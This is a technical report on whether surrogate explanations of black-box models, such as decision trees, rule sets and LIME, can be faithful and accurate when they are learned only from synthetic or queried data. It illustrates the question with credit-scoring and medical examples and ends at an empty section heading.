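# Whether explanations learned only from synthetic data can be accurate and trustworthy

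## What it means to learn an explanation from synthetic data

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a bank's credit model makes predictions from loan applications. The auditor can send the model invented applications but can't see the customers' records, which are private. A common approach is to invent a very large number of applications, record the model's prediction for each, and fit a small, readable model to the results. The readable model serves as an explanation of the bank's model, learned from synthetic data, which is data generated by a procedure rather than recorded from the world. Hospitals that cannot release patient files face the same problem, as do companies that have lost the data they used to train a model.

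An explanation learned from synthetic loan applications can describe the model correctly but still be wrong about borrowers. It may also fail to hold for real applications, even if it is accurate for the synthetic ones.

### Black-box models, surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

A black-box model is a trained model whose outputs an outsider can obtain but whose reasoning nobody can read directly, because the owner keeps the internals secret or because they are too complicated. A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the black-box model and used to explain it. The usual method is to train a transparent model with the black-box model's outputs as labels, as Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) describe in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*.

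The transparent model is typically a decision tree or a rule set. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the applicant is over 50, in which each result leads to another test or to a final prediction. A rule set is a list of if-then statements that together assign a prediction to every input. Each path through a tree is one rule, so it is easy to convert between the two forms. Both have limited capacity, meaning that they can only express functions up to a certain complexity. A deeper tree or a longer list has more capacity, but Yuan and colleagues point out that a tree that follows a complex model closely may have to grow too deep for anyone to read, which defeats its purpose.

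A surrogate *g* is judged by its fidelity to the black-box model *f* and by its accuracy. Fidelity is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for an input *x* drawn from a stated distribution. Accuracy is the probability that a model's prediction matches the true label *y*, which for the surrogate means *g*(*x*) = *y*. An example with five invented loan applicants shows how the two can differ. The surrogate has one rule, which predicts default for applicants with two or more late payments and repayment for the rest.

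| Applicant | Late payments | True outcome | Black-box prediction | Surrogate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | repaid | repay | repay |
| B | 3 | defaulted | default | default |
| C | 2 | repaid | default | default |
| D | 0 | defaulted | repay | repay |
| E | 1 | repaid | default | repay |

The surrogate agrees with the black-box model on four of the five applicants, so its fidelity is 80 percent. Its accuracy is 60 percent (A, B and E), while the black-box model's is 40 percent (A and B). The surrogate is correct about E where the black-box model is wrong, which makes it a better predictor but a worse explanation of that model. The black-box model predicts default after a single late payment, and an auditor who relied on the surrogate would wrongly tell people like E that the black-box model predicts they will repay.

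Fidelity also depends on the mix of applicants. If half of all applicants resembled E and the other four types shared the rest equally, fidelity would drop to 50 percent, though neither model had changed. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless it comes with the distribution used to calculate it. Throughout this report, P is the real distribution of cases the black-box model was trained on or is used on, and Q is the synthetic distribution from which the generated inputs come.

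*Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2018) describes a case from the Spanish bank BBVA that is close to the auditor's. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted model (many small trees whose outputs add up) on 19 attributes of each applicant, using 1,328 mortgage loans from Mexico, 1,025 of which the borrowers had paid off. They then drew a million random inputs, labelled them with the model's predictions and trained a single decision tree on them. Unlike the auditor, they had the loan records, so they could test both models on real borrowers. The original model had an accuracy of 0.79, and the tree averaged 0.739.

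About 77 percent of the borrowers repaid, so predicting repayment for everybody would have scored about 0.77, a little better than the tree. The two accuracies are close, but they don't determine the tree's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the model. With two possible outcomes, a model that is right on 79 percent of borrowers and a tree that is right on 73.9 percent could agree on anywhere from 53 to 95 percent of them.

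Researchers adapt fidelity to their purpose, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists several variants in its catalogue of evaluation methods. One is computed separately for each predicted class, which helps when defaults are rare. Another is computed only in the neighbourhood of a single input, which suits a local surrogate, one meant to hold only near that input. Some studies generate even that neighbourhood artificially. Writers on synthetic data often use "fidelity" for the resemblance between generated and real data. This report calls that resemblance "sample quality", because it is a property of a dataset and does not involve a black-box model.

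### Three settings that are easy to confuse

When an explanation is "learned from synthetic data", the synthetic part may be only the inputs, the inputs and their labels, or whole prediction problems.

The auditor's situation belongs to the query setting, in which only the inputs are artificial. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019) formalize it in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*. They assume that the training data are lost and that the black-box model returns only a predicted class, without a probability. They draw inputs from any distribution they choose, query the model for a label on each, and fit the surrogate, which they call a "copy", to the labelled set. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) presents this freedom to choose the distribution as an advantage, because the procedure then requires no knowledge of the training data.

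Learning from queries is easier than ordinary machine learning in one respect. Every label is exactly what the black-box model outputs for that input, so there is no noise, and a surrogate with enough capacity can fit the whole set without error. Getting more data only requires more queries. However, the synthetic inputs may not resemble real customers. Unceta and colleagues therefore define the rate of disagreement twice, once over the synthetic set and once over the real training data, and note that the two values generally differ a great deal.

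In the generated-label setting, a generator (any model or procedure that produces synthetic data) supplies both the inputs and the labels, and someone learns rules from the resulting table. For example, a bank might publish an artificial table of customers with a column showing who defaulted, and a researcher might fit a tree to it without querying a black-box model. The default column imitates what borrowers do, so any rule in the tree may be a real regularity or an artefact of the imitation. Yang et al. (2026), in *Explain the Synth*, compare explanations from real and generated data and call the difference "explanation shift", which includes relationships that the generator has weakened, removed or introduced. The natural test for such rules is their accuracy on real people. They are faithful to the bank's model only to the extent that the generated labels match that model's predictions.

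The third setting involves a learned explainer, a model trained to explain models it has not seen. Its developers create many artificial problems for which they know or can compute the right explanation. They train the explainer on these problems and their explanations, then apply it to a real model such as the bank's. The explanation may be a rule set or an attribution, which is a number for each feature measuring how much it contributed to a prediction. The synthetic data stands in for the whole range of models the explainer may be applied to, so the danger is that the bank's model resembles none of the artificial ones.

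Evidence from one of these settings is of little use in the other. Even if a tree fits a million queried labels perfectly, that is no evidence that the default column in a generated table is accurate. A generator with an excellent default column may still produce too few of the unusual applications on which the bank's model behaves strangely.

### How synthetic inputs are made

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which makes every value in a feature's permitted range equally likely. It needs only these ranges, not any records. But the inputs for which the model predicts one of the classes may fill a tiny part of the space, so very few samples land there. Unceta and colleagues had this problem with three of their 60 public datasets, even though the real data had balanced classes. They largely fixed it by forcing the synthetic set to contain equal numbers of each predicted class.

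Sampling from simple distributions, for instance a normal curve for each feature, concentrates the inputs around typical values. If the features vary independently, as they do in the simplest versions of both methods, many inputs will be impossible, such as a patient record whose minimum haemoglobin level exceeds its maximum.

Perturbation starts from a real case, changes some of its values and queries the model on the altered versions. LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, works this way. The auditor needs at least one real case and learns only how the model behaves near that case.

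Trained generators learn to imitate a real dataset. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, review the main families:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random noise into artificial records, while the other tries to tell those records from real ones.
- A diffusion model adds noise to real records step by step and trains a network to reverse the process, so that it can later start from pure noise and arrive at a plausible record.
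- A language model produces rows of a table as it would produce text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, distinguish methods that prompt an existing model from methods that fine-tune one, that is, train it further on the task.

GANs, diffusion models and fine-tuned language models all need real records to learn from, so the auditor cannot build them alone. The bank would have to train the generator and give the auditor either the generator or its output.

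### Measures of sample quality and what they miss

The simplest measures compare one feature at a time. *DiffLTM* (2026), which presents a generator for tables, uses a score called Shape. For a numerical column, Shape is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and synthetic values. For a categorical column, it is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the share of rows that would have to change category for the proportions to match. The final score is the average over columns. Shape ignores relationships between columns, so shuffling each column of a real table independently would destroy those relationships but leave the score perfect.

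A companion score, Trend, compares columns in pairs, so it can miss relationships that involve three or more columns. Suppose that each of two warning flags is up for half the borrowers, independently, and that a borrower defaults if and only if exactly one flag is up. Any two of these three columns are then statistically independent. A generator that filled all three by coin flips would score perfectly on Shape and Trend but lose the rule that determines default.

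A more demanding measure is how well a trained classifier can tell real rows from synthetic ones. *TabSCM* (2026) computes a score of 1 − (2 × AUC − 1), where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen real row as more real than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a score of 1, and perfect detection gives a score of 0. Because the classifier uses whole rows, it can detect relationships among many columns at once.

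A high score may reflect good data or a poor classifier. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, tried three types of classifier on the output of six generators for eleven datasets. Carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees consistently detected the synthetic rows better than logistic regression or random forests did, so the same table would have looked better with a weaker classifier. They also examined what made the synthetic rows detectable. In artificial census data from TabSyn, a strong diffusion-based generator, they found education codes that fell between whole numbers, too few people in protective services, and a 17-year-old who had left school around the eighth grade, which is rare at that age in the real data.

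Some of these flaws affect an explanation more than others. Fractional education codes make detection easy but would barely change a rule that splits at high school. A missing group can be harder to detect but matter more to the explanation. If a generator leaves out 1 percent of customers and reproduces everyone else perfectly, even the best classifier can lower the score only to 0.99, and the missing customers may be the ones the auditor is worried about. *DiffLTM* therefore adds a measure that computes Shape within subpopulations, which gives more weight to rare ones.

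The third common measure tests how useful the synthetic data is, rather than how closely it resembles the real data, by training a predictive model on it and testing that model on real data. This is the closest measure to what someone learning rules needs, but it has limits. It covers only one target column, and *TabSCM* notes that it ignores the less informative columns. It averages over the test set, so failures on small groups barely change the score. It also doesn't measure which columns the predictions rely on. If income and postcode carry much the same information, a tree learned from the synthetic table may split on postcode where one learned from the real table would split on income. The score would be almost as high, but the explanation would be very different.

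Kapar and colleagues state that the field has no gold standard and that good performance on one measure does not imply good performance on another. Stoian and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that models trained on synthetic data will predict well because the data statistically resembles real data. All three measures also require real data, so the bank can compute them, but the auditor has to rely on the bank's results.

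Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, study classifiers trained on synthetic inputs under the favourable assumption that real and synthetic inputs follow the same labelling rule. Queried labels satisfy this assumption exactly, because the black-box model labels both. They prove that if some real cases lie where the generator never produces anything, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost optimal on the synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on those cases. This holds however small the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions (roughly, how far one must move the points of one distribution to obtain the other), and no calculation on the synthetic data alone can reveal the problem. They also built a classifier to fail in this way, with an error rate of at most 0.5 percent on generated images and 99.25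 percent on the real photographs those images imitated. Among models trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones.

### Four views and four questions

Researchers respond to the auditor's problem in four ways. Some think querying the model is enough, because the labels come from the model itself and queries are easy to run. Others think realistic samples are enough if the generator is good. A third group would train an explainer on synthetic problems and apply it wherever it is needed. Sceptics argue either that a trustworthy explanation needs real data or that the bank should replace its black-box model with one simple enough to understand directly. These groups disagree on four questions: on which inputs an explanation must agree with the model, whether better samples give better explanations, whether a faithful explanation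 is meaningful, and whether anyone can check an explanation without the real data.

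## The view that querying the model is enough

The simplest response to the auditor's problem is to keep querying the bank's model until the auditor can predict its behaviour. People who favour this approach reason that a surrogate has to describe the model, not the borrowers, and that the model can supply the right label for any input. Querying also avoids the delay and noise that make it harder to learn from loan records. The bank observes one outcome per loan, often years later, and two people with identical applications may have different outcomes, so no classifier can be right about both.

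Because it is easy to run many queries, fidelity is also easy to measure, at least on the synthetic distribution Q. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90 percent of inputs from Q, a fresh sample of a million queries estimates that figure with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. The roughly 266 borrowers held back for testing in the BBVA mortgage study would give a standard error of about 1.8 points.

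### Why copying is not ordinary learning

Unceta and colleagues turn these advantages into a formal argument. Their aim, in the terms of *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, is a copy that mimics the model's decisions over the whole input space. They call the copy's rate of disagreement with the model, on inputs from Q, its fidelity error. It has two parts:

fidelity error on Q = error on the *N* queried inputs + generalization gap

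The generalization gap is the difference between the copy's error on fresh inputs from Q and its error on the inputs used to fit it. A copy with enough capacity makes no error on the inputs used to fit it, and more queries shrink the gap towards zero, so in theory the copy can reproduce the model without loss.

This changes how one should fit the surrogate. Ordinary learners limit a model's capacity so that it does not memorize noise. In the mortgage study, Unceta and colleagues put no limit on the size of their trees, arguing that a limit could only stop a tree from reaching zero error. Because any real set of queries is finite, their later paper recommends the simplest copy whose error stays within a small tolerance of the minimum. An ordinary learner needs held-back data to find the right level of complexity because nobody knows the lowest achievable error in advance, but for a copy that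 error is known to be zero. In one demonstration they copied a neural network with a support vector machine, a classifier whose complexity depends on a single setting, and lowered the setting until the error moved by more than 0.0001. The simpler copy did better on fresh inputs than the most complex one.

They also argue against imitating the real distribution P even when it is available. If customers form two well-separated groups and the model's decision boundary lies in the empty space between them, inputs that resemble real customers will almost never land near the boundary. The copy could then put its boundary somewhere else and show no error on those inputs. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats unusual applicants, or how much an applicant would have to change to get a different decision, needs the copy's boundary to match the model's.

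The argument is weaker in practice when the model rarely makes one of its predictions, which is why Unceta and colleagues balanced their synthetic sets. For uniform queries and two classes, they show that the sampling error is roughly proportional to 1/√(*Np*₊) + 1/√(*Np*₋), where *N* is the number of queries and *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares that receive each prediction. If the model predicts default for one uniform input in a thousand, a million queries produce only about a thousand predicted defaults, and the error depends mostly on that smaller number.

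Their experiments on 60 public datasets broadly support the theory. Decision tree and random forest copies were about as accurate on real data as the models they copied. Logistic regression copies, which can only draw a straight boundary, varied much more. No number of queries can remove the error this limit causes, because the copy cannot express the model's boundary.

Unceta and colleagues also estimated each copy's accuracy on real data by multiplying the original model's accuracy by the copy's fidelity on synthetic data, and the copies generally did better than the estimate. They attribute this partly to mistakes in regions where no real data exist, which lower the copy's fidelity on Q but don't affect its accuracy on P. The formula also underestimates accuracy because it leaves out cases where the model is wrong and the copy, by disagreeing, is right. The copies' better results are therefore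 weaker support for synthetic testing than they first appear.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody could read these trees as explanations. Unceta and colleagues let each tree grow until every leaf held a single sample, and each synthetic set contained a million samples. The theory requires trees this deep, and that depth makes them unreadable. Even with unlimited growth, the trees lost accuracy on the mortgage data. When they copied a second credit model, a logistic regression on variables that mimicked an analyst's hand-built ones, accuracy on real borrowers dropped from 0.77 to an average of 0.71. Unceta and colleagues name two sources of loss in the sampling, the finite set of queries and the difficulty of exploring a space with many features.

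### TREPAN: choosing queries while the tree grows

If the tree has to stay small, it makes sense to query the model where the answers will improve the tree most. TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, does this. They designed it to explain neural networks, but it treats the network as a black box, so it would work on the bank's model too.

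TREPAN first runs the network on its training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's predictions. It then grows a tree from a single node, repeating the same steps.

TREPAN next expands the unexpanded node *n* with the highest score, reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's current agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 40 percent of applicants reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent reach another, where it agrees half the time. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node, where more disagreement remains.

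The tests on the path to a node in TREPAN's tree limit which inputs can reach it. If the path requires two or more late payments and an age under 30, every new query must meet both conditions. TREPAN fills in the features at random within those limits, following each feature's distribution in the training data, and has the network label the result. It continues until the node has at least 1,000 cases, counting both training examples and queries. An ordinary tree algorithm has only the training examples. With the 303 patients in one of Craven and Shavlik's datasets, it would have fewer than 20 cases for choosing a test at a node four even splits down.

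TREPAN looks for the single test that best separates the network's predicted classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. This produces an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least *m* of *n* conditions. For example, a test might require any two of a late payment in the past year, debts above half of income, and less than a year in the current job. One such test can replace several ordinary splits.

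TREPAN stops splitting a node and makes it a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same prediction. In the 1995 experiments, this meant a less than 5 percent chance that the most common class's true share was below 95 percent. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) derives the number of inputs needed to meet this condition. With the 1995 settings, 52 inputs are enough if they all receive the same prediction. The user also sets a maximum tree size, which was 15 internal nodes in the 1995 experiments.

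Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees from the true labels. All the percentages below come from real cases held back for testing.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
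| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees predicted the true labels better than trees trained directly on those labels, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters (DNA sequences that mark where a gene's transcription starts). They were also smaller. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155. On promoters, the extracted tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network, so a good predictor may be a mediocre explanation of the network.

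An experiment in Craven's thesis comes closer to doing without historical records. It used a neural network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Craven ran the network in the simulator while passengers travelled only downwards, recorded 16,623 of its decisions and gave them to TREPAN, which produced a tree with four internal nodes. On new downward traffic, the tree agreed with the network 89.4 percent of the time. When Craven added upward traffic, which was absent from the data used to build the tree, agreement was 90.8 and 91.9 percent in two tests. The tree and the network disagreed mostly where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. This result is encouraging for explaining a model without its training data, but the simulator supplied realistic situations, and the auditor has no simulator for borrowers.

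In its usual form, TREPAN depends heavily on real data. It uses the training examples as cases and copies the distribution of each feature from them. Craven explains that it also takes the candidate thresholds for numerical tests from the values in those examples. When Craven and Shavlik state the task, they assume that the user has both the network and its training data.

### Model extraction from a fitted distribution

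TREPAN models each feature separately, so it can miss relationships between features. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead fits a single distribution to all the features of the training data together. This distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, which resembles several clouds of points, each densest at its centre. The features vary independently within each cloud, but the clouds have different centres, so the mixture can represent relationships such as older applicants tending to have larger savings.

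Their algorithm then grows a tree greedily, choosing the split that looks best at each node. To compare splits, it draws *n* new inputs from the part of the fitted distribution that reaches the node and labels them with the black-box model. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the tree converges as *n* increases to the "exact greedy tree", the one the algorithm would build if it could calculate the value of every split exactly. A large enough finite *n* makes the two trees disagree on no more than any chosen fraction of inputs from the fitted distribution, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

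This theorem is the clearest statement of what queries can achieve, but it does not establish how close the exact greedy tree is to the black-box model. Suppose the model follows the earlier two-flag rule and predicts default when exactly one warning flag is up. Neither flag is informative alone, so a greedy algorithm gains nothing by testing either one first. If a third feature is weakly associated with the predictions, the exact greedy tree tests that feature first, and a small tree may run out of nodes before it tests the flags. Even an infinite number of samples would lead to the same poor choice.

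Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with ordinary trees fitted to the training inputs and the model's predictions, limiting both kinds to 31 nodes. Their trees matched the model better on held-out data in all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On wine classification, they measured agreement with a random forest using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Their tree scored 0.938, compared with 0.890 for the ordinary tree. For a neural network on the same data, the scores were 0.913 and 0.905.

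Their fifth test involved a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The extracted tree chose the same action as the program only slightly more often than the ordinary tree did (86.8 percent of the time versus 83.8 percent). But when each tree controlled the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190, compared with 200 for the program and 35.6 for the ordinary tree. A few disagreements in critical situations can matter more than many elsewhere, and a single fidelity figure does not show where the disagreements occur.

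The trees also exposed a planted mistake. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but deliberately included the time until recurrence as an input, which gives away the answer. That feature appeared in all ten trees they extracted and was the top test in six. A companion paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), describes a user study in which machine learning graduate students used the trees for tasks such as identifying risky subpopulations and found them at least as easy to interpret as the alternatives. The method has to fit its mixture of Gaussians to real records, so a developer with the training data could use it as it stands, but the auditor could not.

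### Queries without records

Patir, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of Blackbox ML Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model creation*, object to this dependence on training data. Their method starts from a random input and changes some of its features until the black-box model assigns it to a chosen class with at least 70 percent confidence. They then train a decision tree on the accepted inputs. The method needs the model's confidence scores, which is more than Unceta and colleagues require, but it does not need the original records.

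In most of Patir and colleagues' tests, trees trained on inputs chosen through the model were more faithful to it than trees trained on the original data. On a shopping dataset with 20 features and five classes, for instance, fidelity was 93.96 percent, compared with 90.94 percent. The researchers argue that a model captures its own representation of the data, so inputs chosen through the model may explain it better than the original records.

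The advantage disappeared as they added features. In a two-class version of the shopping data, fidelity was 100 percent with 10 features, 85 percent with 20, 76 percent with 40 and 52 percent with 75. They explain that the search may vary unimportant features more than important ones, which gives an unrepresentative picture of the model. A defender of querying could reply that the 1,000 inputs they generated each time were very few for 75 features. The experiment doesn't show whether more queries would have helped, because they changed the number of features but not the number of queries.

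### NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), the most recent test of the view, uses an evolutionary algorithm to extract rule sets from neural networks. Each rule lists conditions, such as a measurement above a threshold, and gives a weight to a class. For a given patient, every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to its class, and the class with the highest total is the prediction. A default rule covers patients who fit none of the others. The algorithm keeps a population of 100 rule sets and recombines and alters the more successful ones over 200 generations. A rule set's score is the share of inputs on which its prediction matches the network's. Kodavanti and colleagues call this accuracy, although it measures fidelity to the network.

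They used three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. On each, they trained a network on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle 80, 90 or 95 percent of the distribution, and set the outlying patients aside for a separate test. In one experiment they evolved the rules on real patients, labelled by the network. In another they assumed that the patient records were no longer available and took only each feature's minimum and maximum from the real data. They drew random values between those limits and used the network to label the results.

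The table shows accuracy on held-back patients from the middle of the distribution, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Middle share used | Network | Rules from real inputs | Rules from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 80% | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Breast cancer | 90% | 0.979 | 0.938 | 0.883 |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 0.925 | 0.899 | 0.824 |
| Heart disease | 80% | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.835 |
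| Heart disease | 90% | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.833 |
| Heart disease | 95% | 0.902 | 0.886 | 0.849 |
| Diabetes | 80% | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Diabetes | 95% | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

Random inputs gave worse rules in all nine comparisons. The loss averaged 3.8 percentage points, ranging from 0.7 on diabetes to 7.5 on breast cancer. Among the outlying patients, the loss averaged 2.3 points, and one comparison showed no change.

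Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable in regions where it had little training data. Random inputs often fall in those regions, so the rules reproduce the network's poor predictions there and become less accurate on actual patients. Kodavanti and colleagues still regard the experiment as a "feasibility proof". The rules predict reasonably well, so they see a network as a portable store of knowledge from which others can extract a readable model after the data is gone.

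The table reports accuracy on true labels, which is a problem for both the explanation and the claim. If it reported fidelity, the network would score 1 in every row, since it always agrees with itself. The rules evolved to match the network, but the published results measure how well they match the diagnoses. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the rules describe the network less well, or that they describe it better, including its mistakes.

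The arithmetic used earlier for the mortgage tree puts some limits on fidelity. On breast cancer with the 95 percent split, the rules from real inputs must agree with the network on between 82.4 and 97.4 percent of patients, and those from random inputs on between 74.9 and 89.9 percent. These ranges are wide and overlap, so fidelity might have fallen sharply or even risen. Only the row for breast cancer with the 80 percent split gives a definite answer. The network makes no errors there, so accuracy and fidelity are the same, and fidelity fell from 94.7 percent with real inputs to 92.7 percent with random ones. This small loss is the best evidence in the paper for the view that queries are enough.

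The outlying patients show why the distinction matters. Kodavanti and colleagues are pleased that their rules often predict better than the network for these patients, and that is a good result if the goal is to build a predictor. With the 95 percent split on heart disease, the network is right about 71.9 percent of them and the rules from random inputs are right about 83.4 percent. The two must therefore disagree on at least 11.5 percent of these patients, and a doctor who read the rules as an account of the network would be misled about what it predicts for each patient on whom they disagree.

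Two features of the design also make the results hard to interpret. First, the experiment with random inputs used only as many inputs as the original dataset contained, which for breast cancer is a few hundred. The method's main advantage is supposed to be that it can query the model as many times as needed, so some of the loss may come from using too few queries. Second, the experiment didn't reward brevity, so the feasibility claim rests on rule sets that evolved under no pressure to be readable. When Kodavanti and colleagues did reward brevity in an experiment with real inputs, the rule sets for heart disease with the 95 percent split shrank from an average of 117 conditions to about 5 with almost no loss of accuracy.

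### What more queries cannot fix

Running NeuroRule again with a million random inputs would show how much of the loss comes from sampling error. But the new inputs would be no more like patients than the original ones, because they would come from the same distribution.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the bank's model judges applicants over 50 by their savings and everyone else by their income, and the two criteria give the same answer half the time in each age group. The auditor wants a surrogate with a single rule, based on either savings or income. The auditor draws ages uniformly between 18 and 98, so 60 percent of the queries concern people over 50, but only 10 percent of the bank's real applicants are over 50.

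| Surrogate | Fidelity on uniform queries | Fidelity on real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Savings rule | 80% | 55% |
| Income rule | 70% | 95% |

The auditor picks the savings rule, which is much worse than the income rule for real applicants. With a hundred queries, the auditor might pick the income rule by luck, but with a million, the auditor will almost certainly pick the savings rule.

A defender of queries would answer that the auditor should allow a larger surrogate that first tests age and then applies the appropriate rule. That works here, and it is why Unceta and colleagues insist on enough capacity. It stops working when the model is too complicated for any readable surrogate to match everywhere. Craven had this situation in mind when he decided that TREPAN should concentrate on inputs likely to occur. How the choice of Q determines the best surrogate is a formal question that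 belongs with the dispute over where an explanation must agree with the model.

Craven tested his decision to sample from feature distributions by replacing them with uniform sampling on six tasks. TREPAN still used the training examples, but added uniformly sampled queries to bring each node to 10,000 cases. Fidelity on real test cases became considerably worse on three tasks: heart disease, the stress patterns of English words, and the diagnosis of faults on telephone lines.

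Craven also tried removing the additional queries, so that TREPAN had only the training examples with the network's labels. This clearly reduced fidelity in three tasks and made little difference in two, which is good evidence that queries are usually worth having. On the telephone task, however, a tree built from about 2,400 real cases alone was considerably more faithful than one built from the same cases plus thousands of correctly labelled queries at each node. Craven attributes this to the features of a telephone line depending on one another in ways that TREPAN's simple model of the data failed to represent, so that many of its queries described misleading combinations.

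## The view that realistic samples are enough

Craven's trouble with telephone lines suggests that queries can mislead when they combine features in ways that real lines never do. Some people therefore propose that the generator learn from real data which combinations occur. The bank would train a generator on its customers' records and give the auditor the artificial applications it produces. The auditor would query the credit model on those applications, fit a surrogate to the outputs and expect the surrogate to be accurate for real applicants, without seeing any real records.

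In the ideal case this reasoning is hard to fault. If the synthetic distribution Q were identical to the real distribution P, fidelity on Q would be fidelity on P, and the auditor could measure it as precisely as the number of queries allowed. (How far the two can drift apart as Q departs from P is a question for the dispute over whether better samples give better explanations.)

Realistic queries also make better use of a small surrogate. In the earlier example of savings and income, uniform queries led the auditor to the worse rule because they included too many people over 50. With the bank's real mix of ages, the auditor would have picked the better rule without needing a larger surrogate.

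The bank also has to train the generator only once. After that, a regulator, an outside researcher or another department can inspect the model without the bank releasing any customer's file.

MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic data, makes this case to businesses that need outside parties to validate or certify their models. Its demonstration uses a model trained on more than 32,000 real census records to predict from 12 attributes whether a person has a high income. The company explained the model with SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction by averaging over combinations of the other features. It ran SHAP once with the real records and once with synthetic ones, and reports "no notable difference" between the two sets of plots.

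The design suits the auditor's question because the model stayed the same and only the people differed. But this is a vendor's demonstration on one dataset, and it gives no figure for how closely the attributions agree. Plots that summarize thousands of people would look much the same even if the generator had left out a small group.

The company also generated a table four times the size of the original to study people aged 75 and over, and argues that the extra rows show in more detail how the model treats them. The extra rows can do this because each one is another query to the model. However, the generator learned about this age group from the few such people in the original records, and generating more rows adds no information about what they are like.

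### How LIME explains one prediction

Unlike the auditor, a rejected applicant only wants to know why the model turned down their application. A local surrogate only has to match the model near that application, and the method starts from a real case, so keeping the synthetic inputs realistic might seem easy.

LIME is the best-known method of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier and tested it mainly on text and images. To explain why a model rates a book review as positive, LIME takes these steps:

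1. It represents the review as a list of ones and zeros, one for each word. All the words in the original review have the value 1.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies. For each copy it picks at random how many words to keep, then picks which ones. A deleted word has the value 0.
3. It queries the model on every copy and records the probability the model gives to "positive".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
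5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using no more than a chosen number of words. The coefficient of each word is its attribution.

The linear model *g* minimizes the weighted squared error

L(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros, *f*(*z*) is the model's probability and *g*(*z*′) is the surrogate's. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02, so it barely affects the fit. A user who chooses a larger σ gets an explanation of a wider region, and possibly a different explanation.

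Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's attributions on models simple enough to inspect. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words.

Another of their examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy was 57.3 percent on web pages the researchers had collected separately. An explanation fitted to artificial text had exposed a fault that testing on real held-out posts had not, because those posts contained the same headers.

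These successes count against the view that realism is essential. LIME identified the words the models used even though it relied on reviews with random words missing, which nobody writes. Deleting a word is a reasonable way to find out whether a model depends on it. LIME has more difficulty with tables, where it usually can't delete a feature and has to give it another value.

The random copies also introduce some instability, so two runs on the same application can produce different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling around an input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Using more queries reduces the variation between runs, although copies can still describe impossible people.

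### Impossible neighbours

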